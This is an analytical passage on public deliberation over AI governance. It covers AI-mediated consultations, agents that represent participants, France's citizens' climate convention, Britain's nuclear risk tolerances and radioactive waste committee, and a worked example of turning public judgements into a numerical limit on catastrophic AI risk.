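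AI mediation may also change who takes part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of deliberation tasks, such as summarising arguments or checking facts, and randomly varied whether a human or an AI system would do each one. Assigning tasks to AI lowered respondents' interest in taking part by 0.30 points, about 0.15 of a standard deviation, and their rating of the deliberation's quality by 0.29 points. Respondents particularly disliked AI for summarising and organising arguments, which many researchers consider its most promising use.

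The penalty is larger than average for people who worry about AI. By the study's estimates, it is about 0.47 points for someone one standard deviation more worried than average about AI's risks, and 0.13 for someone one standard deviation less worried. An AI-run consultation on AI risk would therefore tend to lose the people most concerned about that risk, and matching the group on age and education would not correct for their absence.

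The survey measured stated interest in a hypothetical event, and people may like a mediator more after using one. Governments are already trying such tools in consultations about AI. Washington, D.C. used an AI-moderated platform at a public listening session in July 2025, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025).

AI tools might also help people accept a decision they still disagree with. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, ran an experiment with 181 people on questions such as the minimum wage. Some participants could explore recordings of people describing their experiences to an AI interviewer. Every participant then saw decisions that went against their preference. Those who had explored the recordings trusted the process more and considered it more legitimate.

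### Agents that speak for people

Google DeepMind has let AI agents take people's places in the discussion. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with 746 Americans. Participants divided a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic. For privacy, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. Each participant tried three processes in random order.

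| Process | Satisfaction out of 10 | Fairness compared with a single AI |
|---|---|---|
| The participant talks with four AI agents that play other people | 7.6 | 0.30 standard deviations higher |
| An agent interviews the participant, then speaks for them | 6.9 | 0.25 standard deviations higher |
| A single AI interviews the participant and writes the budget alone | 6.1 | – |

People were most satisfied when they spoke for themselves, but they rated being represented as about equally fair, and the small difference could be due to chance. Using a separate questionnaire, Anthis and colleagues calculate that representation closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and speaking in person. On the ten-point scale in the table, representation closed 53 per cent of the gap.

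No participant talked to another human in any of the three processes. Participants split evenly when asked to compare an agent with a discussion among people, but they had not tried the discussion.

Participants' own budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they spoke for themselves and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. Much of that shift may come from asking the question twice, because few people who divide 100 per cent among four priorities twice will enter the same numbers. The study had no group that only answered twice, so only the 1.5-point difference between the processes can clearly be attributed to taking part in person.

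The researchers also ran 5,947 deliberations among agents that represented simulated people. They measured each person's influence by how close the final budget came to the one that person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

Someone who wants a 40–30–20–10 split and gets 25–25–25–25 has differences of 15, 5, 5 and 15, which gives a similarity of 80.

Simulated people gained influence when they told their agents to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Asking for specific numbers and speaking later also increased influence. Agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than agents that ran on four rival models. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference.

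Human participants would have a reason to use these tricks. Participants with less cooperative agents liked being represented more, compared with speaking for themselves, and one complained that "my agent was steamrolled". Four in five were at least moderately worried about manipulation. An organiser could cap message length, rotate the speaking order and give everyone the same model. Stubbornness is harder to regulate, because some people have good reason to refuse a compromise.

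When the simulated agents in the same project drafted a written policy instead of a budget, they agreed at the earliest opportunity in every deliberation. The researchers switched to budgets because a fixed total forces a choice. The same reasoning applies to human panels, so an organiser who wants to know how people weigh privacy against convenience should give them a fixed total to divide.

### Fear after a talk, optimism after a forum

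The audience at the Harvard talk left with higher estimates of the chance of extinction, while participants in the Stanford lab's forums with Meta left more positive about AI. These results are compatible because the Harvard question was about a possible future catastrophe and the Stanford question was about AI's effect on people's own lives. Someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still fear what later AI systems might do.

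The two groups probably moved in different directions because they received different information. At Harvard, Soares argued that AI could end humanity, while the forum participants read about the design of chatbots, agents and smart glasses. The participants also differed, since nearly everyone in the Harvard audience already considered the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. That makes the audience more like a group from Boulder than a table at a deliberative poll. But people at a lecture barely talk to one another, so one-sided information explains their shift better than group pressure does.

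Repeated questioning could have contributed to both shifts, since neither figure subtracts the change in a control group. The designs also can't show whether the same people would have become fearful at one event and optimistic at the other.

Researchers could settle part of this by randomly assigning members of one sample to a talk by Soares, a talk by someone who thinks the risk is small, a deliberation with both speakers, or the questionnaires alone. Everyone would answer both questions immediately afterwards and again six months later. If answers differed widely between the two talks, a consultation on acceptable risk would need at least two briefings by experts who disagree, each given to a random half of the participants, and would need to include the gap between the halves in its published margin of error.

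## What decision-makers did with the results

Even a well-measured public judgement changes nothing unless someone with power acts on it. Decision-makers can respond at four levels.

| Level | What the decision-maker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | Receives the results or thanks the participants | Snohomish County Council, July 2026 |
| Answered with reasons | Explains what it accepts and refuses, and why | The British government on GM crops, 2004 |
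| Partly adopted | Makes a rule that does some of what participants asked | France's limit on short domestic flights |
| Adopted | Makes a rule that does what participants asked | OpenAI's clarification on political content |

A higher level isn't always better for participants. A refusal with reasons may be more useful to them than a weakened rule that officials present as acceptance, because they can dispute the reasons.

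### Why agreement doesn't show influence

A rule can match a recommendation without resulting from it. Officials may have planned the rule already, or participants may have got the idea from an official who briefed them.

In 2020 the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, an assembly of 150 people, asked the government to end domestic flights by 2025 wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. The government set the limit at two and a half hours. Réseau Action Climat (2020), a network of French environmental groups, pointed out that President Emmanuel Macron's plan to close some routes under two and a half hours dated from before the convention. If so, the government kept to its existing plan rather than partly adopting the convention's proposal.

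Better evidence would include the decision-maker's position before the consultation, a change afterwards, and something that links the change to the consultation, such as distinctive wording or a published explanation. OpenAI's clarification meets that standard.

Comparing proposals that narrowly passed the assembly's threshold with those that narrowly missed it could also help show whether formal approval affects what Snohomish County Council adopts. If the council eventually adopts proposals that passed with 81 per cent support far more often than proposals that missed with 79 per cent, the assembly's approval would probably explain the difference, because the proposals were almost equally popular. This would be a rough test because so few proposals were near the threshold.

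### The French Citizens' Convention for Climate

The convention grew out of the Yellow Vests protests, which a planned rise in the carbon tax helped to set off in November 2018. The protesters opposed policies that many people considered unfair to the poor. Macron announced the convention the following April. In July 2019 the prime minister asked its members for measures that would cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice".

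Macron promised that the proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulation. In return, members had to write proposals that were ready to become law. Six legal experts helped them. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, who were among 30 researchers observing the sessions, wrote in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (2022) that they knew of no other citizens' assembly with such support.

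The organisers chose members to match the population on traits such as age, education and region, but not on attitudes to climate change. The members were more concerned about the environment than the French public. They met for seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020, at a total cost of €6.7 million. They did most of their work in five groups, which covered housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production.

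In the final session, members voted on 44 blocks of measures. They rejected one, a 28-hour working week, and approved the other 43, which contained 149 proposals. A lower speed limit on motorways won 60 per cent, and every other approved block won at least 85 per cent. These large majorities are less impressive than they look, because most members were voting on measures they had not examined in their own discussions (Courant 2021, *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*).

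A week later Macron accepted 146 proposals and vetoed three: the speed limit, a 4 per cent tax on dividends, and a change to the preamble of the constitution. The promise may also have weakened by then. An MP's question in the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de la convention citoyenne pour le climat* describes him as ready to open a "without filter" discussion of the 146, and offering to discuss proposals is a weaker commitment than promising to pass them on unchanged.

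The government reworked many of the proposals into a single climate bill, which it submitted in February 2021. Members of the National Assembly put forward more than 7,000 amendments, and parliament agreed on the law that July. Macron had also planned a referendum on adding environmental protection to Article 1 of the constitution, but he did not get the parliamentary support needed to hold it.

### Competing counts of the proposals

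Estimates of how many proposals the government carried out range from a tenth to a half. A news story republished by Modern Ghana gives the government's own figures. Foulon and Delage compared the proposals with the bill of May 2021 in *An Analysis of the Climate Bill*, an article from the climate consultancy Carbone 4. Courant counted the bill and the government's executive measures together. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith examined the same question four years later in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (2025).

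| What the count covers | Implemented or unchanged | Modified, partial or in progress | Not taken up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's own figures, early 2021 | 75 (50%) | 71 (48%) | 3 (2%) |
| Bill of May 2021 (Carbone 4) | 18 (12%) | 105 (70%) | 26 (17%) |
| Bill and executive measures, June 2021 (Courant) | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Longer-term policy (2025 study) | 20% | 51% | 29% |

The government's first two figures add up to 146, the number of proposals Macron had not vetoed, so officials counted everything they had not openly refused as either done or under way. At the other extreme, the campaign group European Alternatives counts only 15 proposals as effectively implemented.

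The two independent counts from spring 2021 agree on how few proposals survived unchanged but differ widely on how many the government dropped, probably because they use different criteria for whether a proposal was diluted or rejected. For example, the convention wanted to ban advertising for the products with the highest emissions, but the bill banned it only for fossil fuels. Courant says the bill excluded the proposal, while Foulon and Delage describe a much narrower version of it.

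Some proposals were impossible to classify in 2021. Members wanted a carbon score on all consumer goods and services, for example, but the bill made a label depend on an evaluation of trials. The Convention citoyenne pour le climat (2021) complained in its review that the bill didn't specify which trials.

The counts also measure different things. Macron promised to pass the proposals on unchanged, though parliament could still have rejected them. The fairest test of his promise is therefore how many proposals the government passed on intact, and Courant's 10 per cent comes closest to measuring that. The 2025 study is the better source on whether the convention changed French policy, and it concludes that the impact was greater than people generally assume. A network for climate assemblies published the study, so its authors may have been inclined to a generous reading.

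Every count gives small and large proposals equal weight, although their effects on emissions differ enormously. The government estimated that its measures would achieve between half and two-thirds of the required cut, and France's High Council on Climate suggested that the true figure was lower. The shortfall can't be blamed entirely on the government, because nobody had worked out whether the 149 proposals together would have reached the target.

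At an extra session in February 2021, members graded the government's follow-up 3.3 out of 10 on average. About 20 of the 96 who gave a grade seem to have given zero in protest, regardless of what the government had done. Without those zeros, the average would still have been only about 4.2. The same members gave citizens' assemblies in general 7.6 out of 10 for their potential to improve democracy.

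### When decision-makers act on a panel's advice

The French record is not unusually bad. According to Giraudet and colleagues, research on nearly 200 panels of randomly chosen citizens suggests that most had little effect because politicians picked the conclusions they liked. Ireland is the main exception. Three referendums followed its citizens' assemblies, and voters agreed with the assembly in two of them.

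A referendum makes it harder for a government to quietly drop a recommendation, although politicians still decide whether to call one. The French members could have asked for a referendum on many of their measures but voted not to. Courant reports that some of them had trusted the government to act and later regretted the decision.

The cases suggest four conditions that make uptake more likely, though there are too few cases to show how much each one matters.

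- **Power.** The body that commissions a panel can carry out the advice itself. Macron could put most of the proposals into a bill or a decree, but could not change the constitution without parliament.
- **A narrow question.** The British juries considered only how to trade accuracy against explanation, and the data regulator used their findings. The French convention had to cover most of the economy.
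- **Timing.** Advice is most useful while officials are still drafting. The government's climate bill came eight months after the French members finished, early enough for them to shape it but also late enough for ministries and lobbyists to rework their proposals.
- **A duty to reply.** The prime minister's letter recommended bringing members back to assess the government's response, which gave them a public occasion to object. California's agencies, by contrast, need to use the findings of Engaged California only where "practicable".

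Averchenkova and colleagues found that the French government responded better to more detailed recommendations, and to those that relied on incentives instead of regulation. Detail may not be the cause, because members could probably write the most detailed proposals where ministries had already done much of the work, and the government would have found those proposals easier to accept anyway. The same study also found that some of the recommendations had not been part of the established political debate before the convention, which is better evidence of influence.

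### Follow-up to the AI consultations

Snohomish County's assembly presented its report to the county council on 8 July 2026. The council had not promised to adopt anything. *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots*, a Herald editorial published before the assembly met, described the assembly's task as drafting recommendations for the council to consider. Council members told KNKX that they would take the proposals seriously and consider making them law. Jared Mead, who co-sponsored the resolution supporting the assembly, expected some proposals to be "crazy and unimplementable" and others to be ideas the council could not have thought of.

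The headline of Richmond (2026), *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, suggests that the council has so far acknowledged the assembly's work. New America's announcement of a November event about the assembly, with Mead among the speakers, mentions that the assembly approved 35 recommendations, but not that the council adopted any. No news outlet appears to have reported an adoption since.

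The council probably wasn't acting on the assembly's recommendations when it paused the development of data centres in late June. The pause will last at least six months while the council works on permanent policies (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). It fits the concerns of some assembly members, who had written environmental recommendations about data centres, but the council acted about two weeks before it formally received the report. Mead had watched the assembly's final vote and could have picked up the concern there, though nothing public shows that this happened.

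Colorado's AI Act shows that a deliberation may matter little once a law is already in trouble. Fox-Sowell reported for StateScoop that the original act required companies to assess the risk of bias, tell people when AI was involved in important decisions about them, and offer an appeal. The legislature tried to amend the act in August 2025. The Kiowa County Press reports that a compromise collapsed when technology companies objected, and the sponsor rewrote the bill to postpone the act instead. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* moved the starting date from February to June 2026.

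The Stanford lab held its deliberation in October, two months after the compromise collapsed, so the pressure to change the law already existed. The Gazette reported that a state working group later agreed on a plan to repeal and replace the act, with Governor Jared Polis's support. The plan kept an up-front notice when AI is involved in a decision, but the original act already required notice, so keeping it doesn't show that the deliberation had any influence. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's project page lists no legislator or agency that had agreed to respond, and it is unclear whether the working group considered the results.

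It is also unclear what Meta and the other companies changed after their forums. Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, writes in its *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* that "unclear impact" is one of the weaknesses of consultations run by AI companies. Chwalisz also complains that the companies choose the questions and that the results bind nobody, and asks whether such exercises are real oversight or a sophisticated way for a company to look legitimate.

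A new privacy setting in a Meta product would not show that the 2023 forum influenced the company. Before they deliberated, most participants already supported letting a chatbot remember users who knew about it, so Meta had good reason to offer such a setting anyway. Meta could show influence by publishing what its chatbots did with old conversations before the forum, what it changed, and which result led to the change.

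### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Some proposals would give citizens much more than an advisory role in a company's consultation. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, argues for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. The argument runs as follows:

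1. The heads of leading AI companies say that development may be moving too fast, but no company or country wants to slow down alone.
2. Each would still prefer a shared slowdown to a race, if it could trust the others to take part.
3. Trust requires a way to verify what the others are doing, and a witness whom all sides believe.
4. Evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, can't reassure a rival company or government.
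5. A representative and independent assembly could supply the missing credibility.

The second step is the crux. Landemore compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters who cooperate catch a stag, while any hunter who gives up on the others can catch a hare alone. Suppose two countries each choose whether to slow down or race. A country receives *a* if both slow down, *b* if it races while the other slows down, *c* if both race, and *d* if it slows down while the other races. If *q* is the probability that the other country slows down, slowing down is the better choice when:

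q × a + (1 − q) × d > q × b + (1 − q) × c

With made-up values of 10, 8, 5 and 0 for *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, a country should slow down if it is more than about 71 per cent sure that the other will. A trusted witness could raise its confidence above that level. But if winning the race is worth 12 instead of 8, racing is better however much the two countries trust each other, so a witness can't help.

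Landemore prefers the first set of values because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that thinks catastrophe is very unlikely will value the lead more highly. The proposal therefore depends partly on governments already agreeing about the size of the risk.

The last step also needs more support. Like any lay panel that judges a company's conduct, the assembly would need independent inspectors to establish the facts. It could still choose the thresholds that inspectors apply, which evaluators engaged by the companies can't credibly do. Recruitment would be harder, because a credible assembly would have to include people from China. It is difficult to select them by lottery, protect them and let them speak freely without the cooperation of the Chinese government, from which the assembly is meant to be independent.

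### Whether a panel can speak for the public

Suppose the organisers solve those problems. Why should anyone who didn't take part accept the result? The usual case for a panel's authority has four steps:

1. A lottery produces a panel that resembles the public.
2. The members' judgements improve as they learn and discuss.
3. The panel's final view is therefore roughly what the public would think if everybody did the same.
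4. Decision-makers should follow that view, even where it differs from what the public thinks now.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to the fourth step. As Giraudet and colleagues summarise her objection, citizens' assemblies are "democratic shortcuts" that illegitimately bypass the will of the wider public if governments rely on them too much. The more the members learn, the less they think like the rest of the public, which has to defer to people it did not choose and can't remove.

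American participants in Meta's 2023 forum turned against using old conversations without telling users. A company that banned the practice for that reason might have gone against what most Americans thought that month. Supporters would call this following informed opinion, while Lafont would say the company still owed the public the arguments that persuaded the participants.

In France, the gap was partly due to a lack of public attention. Giraudet and colleagues found that the convention did not win significant support from the wider public, and that its members and the public were sceptical of each other. Courant, however, cites studies suggesting that French voters would have approved almost all the recommendations. Both can be true, because people may agree with a measure in a survey without caring enough to put pressure on a government that weakens it.

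One reply to Lafont is to let the public decide in a referendum after the panel has reported. Landemore and other theorists have suggested this combination, and Ireland shows that it can work. Voters who haven't studied the issue can treat the panel's advice as a cue from people like themselves, and Giraudet and colleagues cite evidence from the United States, Canada and Ireland that such panels build public support. This answers the objection well within a country, but not for a binding global assembly, because no institution can hold a worldwide referendum.

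Another reply is that even an imperfect panel includes more of the people who bear the risk than the current arrangement does. A few companies and two governments largely control the pace of AI, and most people affected by their decisions can't vote for any of them. But being more representative than a company's board doesn't give a panel of 1,000 people the right to make binding decisions for eight billion.

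The two sides come closest to agreeing if the assembly publishes its judgement and governments and companies have to respond in public. People who disagree could then use or challenge the assembly's reasons before anyone makes a rule. The assembly would lose the power to impose a slowdown, but it could still say publicly whether a company or country had kept its commitments.

### The Citizens' Track and the capacity to respond

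The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign supported by organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, aims to build public deliberation into international AI governance. It would combine local assemblies with deliberation among citizens from around the world. In July 2026, it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum, and in September it was designing a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies.

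The local half of the campaign fits Chwalisz's view that the most practical AI governance is emerging in cities and regions, which can test and adapt rules quickly. Chwalisz cites more than 150 examples. A town can decide whether its schools use a chatbot that remembers pupils, but it can't limit the danger from a model trained on another continent. The global half could address that danger, but the goals on the campaign's website don't include requiring any government or company to reply.

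Even a willing government may struggle to use what citizens tell it. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), Weinberg argues that the technology for large deliberations already exists, but public institutions lack the staff, purchasing rules, auditing capacity and legal frameworks to govern it. Officials who can't evaluate a tool depend on the company that sells it, and may not notice when the tool's summaries leave out a minority's concerns.

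Weinberg recommends hiring people who understand AI, setting common standards for the tools, and paying for open-source platforms. Carnegie's role in Engaged California gives it an interest in such investment, but also direct experience of the problem. More capacity alone would not have saved the French proposals, which already had lawyers, technical advisers and a large budget behind them. They mainly lacked a firm government commitment about what would happen next.

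AI could make such a commitment easier to check. Weinberg suggests using it to compare recommendations with later laws and decisions, and to keep auditable records of how officials weighed or discarded what citizens said. People would still have to decide when a diluted proposal stops being the same proposal, which is the dispute behind the differing French counts. Participants could settle this before they go home by writing beside each recommendation the smallest change they would accept as carrying it out.

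## How public judgements can become a limit on acceptable risk

Nobody can check whether a developer has respected the public's view of acceptable risk unless that view is written down as a number. Developers haven't published such numbers even for their own risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On setting a risk tolerance, Meta scored highest, at 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 16 and xAI at 13. The other nine scored below 10.

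| Developer | Harm that the framework describes | Highest probability it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack | Not stated |
| Meta | A list of outcomes to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from scams | Not stated |
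| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a definition | Not stated |

Almost every company scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on its risk tolerance. The scores reflect only what the frameworks contain, so a company may have stricter limits that it keeps private. Anthropic's scores are based on its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

### Why a capability trigger is not a tolerance

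Most frameworks rely on capability triggers, which require the company to add certain safeguards once a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Some triggers are precise. For example, OpenAI has one for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies if a leap between model generations takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But a trigger only specifies when stronger safeguards are due, not how much danger may remain once they are in place, which a tolerance would specify.

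Suppose two companies have the same trigger for safeguards, a model that can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen. One company's safeguards stop 99 out of 100 attempts to misuse it, and the other's stop 9,999 out of 10,000. If 1,000 people tried each year, ten a year would get through at the first company and one every ten years at the second. Both companies would have followed their frameworks. No company in the evaluation showed in advance that its safeguards would keep the risk below a stated tolerance.

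Some frameworks also measure risk relative to competitors. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to consider weakening its safeguards if a rival had already released a system as dangerous without them, because Anthropic would then add little risk. If every company reasons this way, each can add little risk while the total exceeds what the public would accept.

### What the European code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than most frameworks, but it leaves the choice of limit to developers. Following the code is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and developers may choose another, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. Developers who sign it must:

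- define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached
- justify why using those tiers keeps the risk acceptable, with a safety margin for errors and surprises
- go ahead with a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable

Developers must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but a rating such as "moderate" is enough. Surveys of lay people appear only as an optional way to learn about matters such as a model's effects on people. Developers must say whether outsiders influence the decision to proceed, but they could comply by explaining that none do.

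The wording was the same in August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. The code does allow tiers to include estimates of risk, so a developer could adopt a limit set by the public without any change to the code. Regulators could also compare a developer's justification with such a limit, which would be more informative than comparing it with the developer's own idea of "acceptable".

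### Sizewell B and Britain's limits on nuclear risk

The closest precedent for a published limit comes from British nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, a lawyer, led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor from January 1983 to March 1985 and delivered his report, *Sizewell B Public Inquiry*, to the government in December 1986. He wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", but that the public had too little information to understand how nuclear regulation worked. He therefore called on the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, to publish guidelines on tolerable risk.

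The idea was new, and many experts thought the figures were too uncertain and too difficult for most people. Some said that discussing them would only provoke objections. The regulator still published a discussion document on 4 February 1988, according to Hansard (1988), the record of parliamentary debates. The regulator invited comments and released them all that November. Michael Barnes, another lawyer, then examined the document at an inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, and the regulator issued a revised edition in 1992.

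HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of a benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it and will reduce it further where possible. They accept a risk when they are content to take it more or less as it is. The revised edition gives four figures for an individual's yearly risk of death:

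| Yearly risk of death | What the figure means | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that workers in any industry should tolerate | Roughly the highest risk that large groups of British workers already ran |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that a member of the public should tolerate from any large industrial plant | A tenth of the limit for workers, and about the same as the risk of dying in traffic |
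| 1 in 100,000 | The benchmark for a member of the public near a new nuclear power station | Barnes's inquiry |
| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable to a member of the public | Small compared with everyday risks, and about the same as the risk of electrocution at home |

An operator that meets the limit must still keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the gain, and must spend proportionately more when the risk is close to the limit.

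### Who chose the nuclear numbers

Members of the public had very little influence on these numbers. Regulators, scientists and the chairman of an industrial gas company wrote the document. To set the workers' limit, they looked at the risks people already ran, much as Chauncey Starr had done. They gave little reason for making the public's limit ten times stricter, writing only that "it seems clear" it should be at least that strict. They did not survey the public or convene a citizens' jury, and the revised edition does not attribute any of its figures to the written comments.

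Barnes had the clearest outside influence on the numbers. He proposed that no member of the public should face a yearly risk above 1 in 100,000 from the Hinkley Point reactor. The regulator made this the benchmark for all new nuclear stations, partly because engineers could broadly achieve it, but kept 1 in 10,000 as the general limit. Barnes also proposed a maximum average risk of 1 in 5,000 for workers. The regulator used this only as a check for managers, because a company could lower the average by counting more people who rarely face radiation.

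The public inquiries therefore made the regulator explain itself and gave outsiders a way to challenge its figures, but officials still chose those figures. The regulator left "Parliament and the public" to decide the larger question of whether nuclear power's benefits justify its risks.

AI regulators could copy this process but shouldn't copy the numbers. If a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, each person's risk of dying in it is a tenth of the chance that it happens. Limiting each person's risk to 1 in 10,000 a year would therefore permit a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, or about 7 per cent over 75 years.

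HSE recognised the same problem on a smaller scale and considered the risk to society separately. The Thames Barrier's designers had to keep the yearly chance of a freak tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000. HSE concluded from this limit and a study of chemical plants at Canvey Island that a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 was perhaps the most society would tolerate for any major disaster. It added that people might reasonably demand a lower risk where they had a choice, as they did with nuclear power.

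The 1988 edition also suggested limiting a whole programme of modern reactors to one considerable accident in 10,000 years. The 1992 edition instead favoured a limit for each plant, partly because nobody knew how safe future designs would be. But limits on individual plants don't cap the total risk. If 50 AI models each had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be about 1 in 200.

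### How the radioactive waste committee combined facts and values

Another British body gave the public a more definite role. The Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) began work in 2003, after protests and a rejected planning application had left the country without a long-term plan for its most dangerous nuclear waste. Its report, CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006), explains how it compared 14 options, including long-term storage and deep burial:

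1. Members of the public and interested groups helped to identify what mattered, and the committee organised this into 11 main criteria, such as safety, cost and the burden on future generations.
2. Specialists scored each option on the criteria.
3. Four citizens' panels, 15 schools, thousands of people in discussion groups and a range of interested organisations gave their views on how much each criterion mattered.
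4. The committee took these views into account and set the final weights itself, at meetings open to the public.
5. A computer model multiplied each score by its weight and added up the results. The committee then changed the scores and weights to see whether the ranking changed.

The weights reflected how much the options differed as well as how much people cared. If every option is equally quiet, noise gets no weight, even if people hate it. The committee gave 23.3 per cent each to security and to public safety over the first 300 years, and 16 per cent each to flexibility and to the burden on future generations.

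The discussion groups ranked the environment first, but CoRWM's weights put it sixth, at 7.1 per cent. The committee considered its weights largely consistent with what it had heard. The difference may have arisen because the options differed little in their effects on the environment, or because the committee cared less about the environment than the groups did, but the ranking and the final weight alone can't show which.

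For the most radioactive waste, the disagreement did not change the result. Deep burial came first in every test, including one that gave more weight to the environment and marked burial down on other criteria to reflect environmental groups' concerns. The weight on flexibility would have had to rise from 16 to about 35 per cent for storage to come first. The scores for uranium were much closer, and a small change in the weights could have reversed the result. By testing the weights, the committee learned which decisions public values could change.

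The model, however, excluded cost and any harm after 300 years, which the committee considered separately. The members also discussed the options as a whole, and *Public and Stakeholders Engagement in the Decision-processes* (Espejo, 2006) quotes an independent evaluator who found that this discussion influenced the recommendations more than the model did. The government accepted deep burial in October 2006, according to IEMA's *Radioactive waste disposal plan* (2006).

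AI companies could divide the work in the same way, with specialists estimating what each safeguard achieves and the public judging how much each result matters. But these weights only rank options. If all 14 options had been far too dangerous, one would still have ranked first. To set a limit, companies would need to ask people how much risk they would accept in return for a stated benefit.

### A worked example with an invented public

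The public's answers in this example are invented, as are the benefits and the effect of waiting. The forecasts are real.

Suppose organisers recruit a few thousand people at random, brief them, and ask them to choose between going ahead with a new generation of AI now and waiting three years. Going ahead now will lead to treatments that save a million lives a year. If they wait, three million people will die who could have lived, but safety work will reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 to 1 in 10,000. A catastrophe is again the death of at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The organisers tell different random groups that going ahead now carries different levels of risk.

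| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 if AI goes ahead now | Share who would go ahead (invented) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 (0.05%) | 68% |
| 1 in 500 (0.2%) | 50% |
| 1 in 100 (1%) | 31% |
| 1 in 20 (5%) | 9% |

The organisers announced beforehand that they would set the limit at the risk where support falls to half, which is 0.2 per cent. To avoid a three-year delay, these people would accept a risk 0.19 percentage points higher than that of waiting, or about 0.063 points per year of delay.

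That answer contains an implicit value judgement that a death in a catastrophe is twice as bad as a death from a missing treatment, perhaps because this public cares about whether civilisation recovers. An extra risk of 0.19 percentage points means about 1.5 million expected deaths, half the three million lives that going ahead would save. Someone who only counted lives would accept a risk of up to 0.385 per cent.

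The organisers also ask whether there is a chance of catastrophe that people would refuse whatever the benefit. Half would refuse anything above 0.5 per cent. If each year of delay counts equally, the complete rule is:

limit = 0.01% + 0.063% × years of delay avoided, but never more than 0.5%

Under the first part of the rule, avoiding a ten-year delay would justify a risk of 0.64 per cent. That is above the 0.5 per cent ceiling, so the ceiling would apply instead. The rule covers only the years to 2030, so the organisers would need a similar limit for later years. Otherwise, a developer could comply by postponing the danger to 2031.

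### When the forecast decides the result

The invented limit of 0.2 per cent lies between real expert forecasts for slow and fast AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey of experts on the chance of an AI catastrophe of the same size. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, the median forecast is 0.08 per cent by 2030. If it progresses so fast that it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work, the median is 1 per cent.

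| Limit set by the public (invented) | Slow progress: 0.08% | Rapid progress: 1% | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Wait | Wait | The public's values |
| 0.2% | Go ahead | Wait | The forecast |
| 0.5% | Go ahead | Wait | The forecast |
| 2% | Go ahead | Go ahead | The public's values |

Any limit from 0.08 per cent to just under 1 per cent gives the same pair of results. A country with a limit of 0.09 per cent and one with a limit of 0.9 per cent would both still need to know which forecast applied to them, and more consultation wouldn't help them find out.

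The two forecasts describe different futures, not the views of rival groups of experts. But experts disagree about which future is coming, and they can also disagree about the danger itself. In the 2022 tournament, for instance, the AI experts' estimate was six times the superforecasters'. If the public had set a limit of 5 per cent for the century, the risk would have been above the limit by the AI experts' estimate and below it by the superforecasters'.

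Three other inputs could change the result:

- **The safety margin.** Halving the limit to 0.1 per cent, to allow for errors, would still let AI go ahead under slow progress. Dividing it by three would give 0.067 per cent, and AI would have to wait in both futures. The European code leaves the size of the margin to developers, so a choice that sounds technical could override the public's answer.
- **The benefits.** Rapid progress would probably bring cures sooner too, so people might accept more risk in return. In this example they would still refuse a 1 per cent chance, because it exceeds their ceiling.
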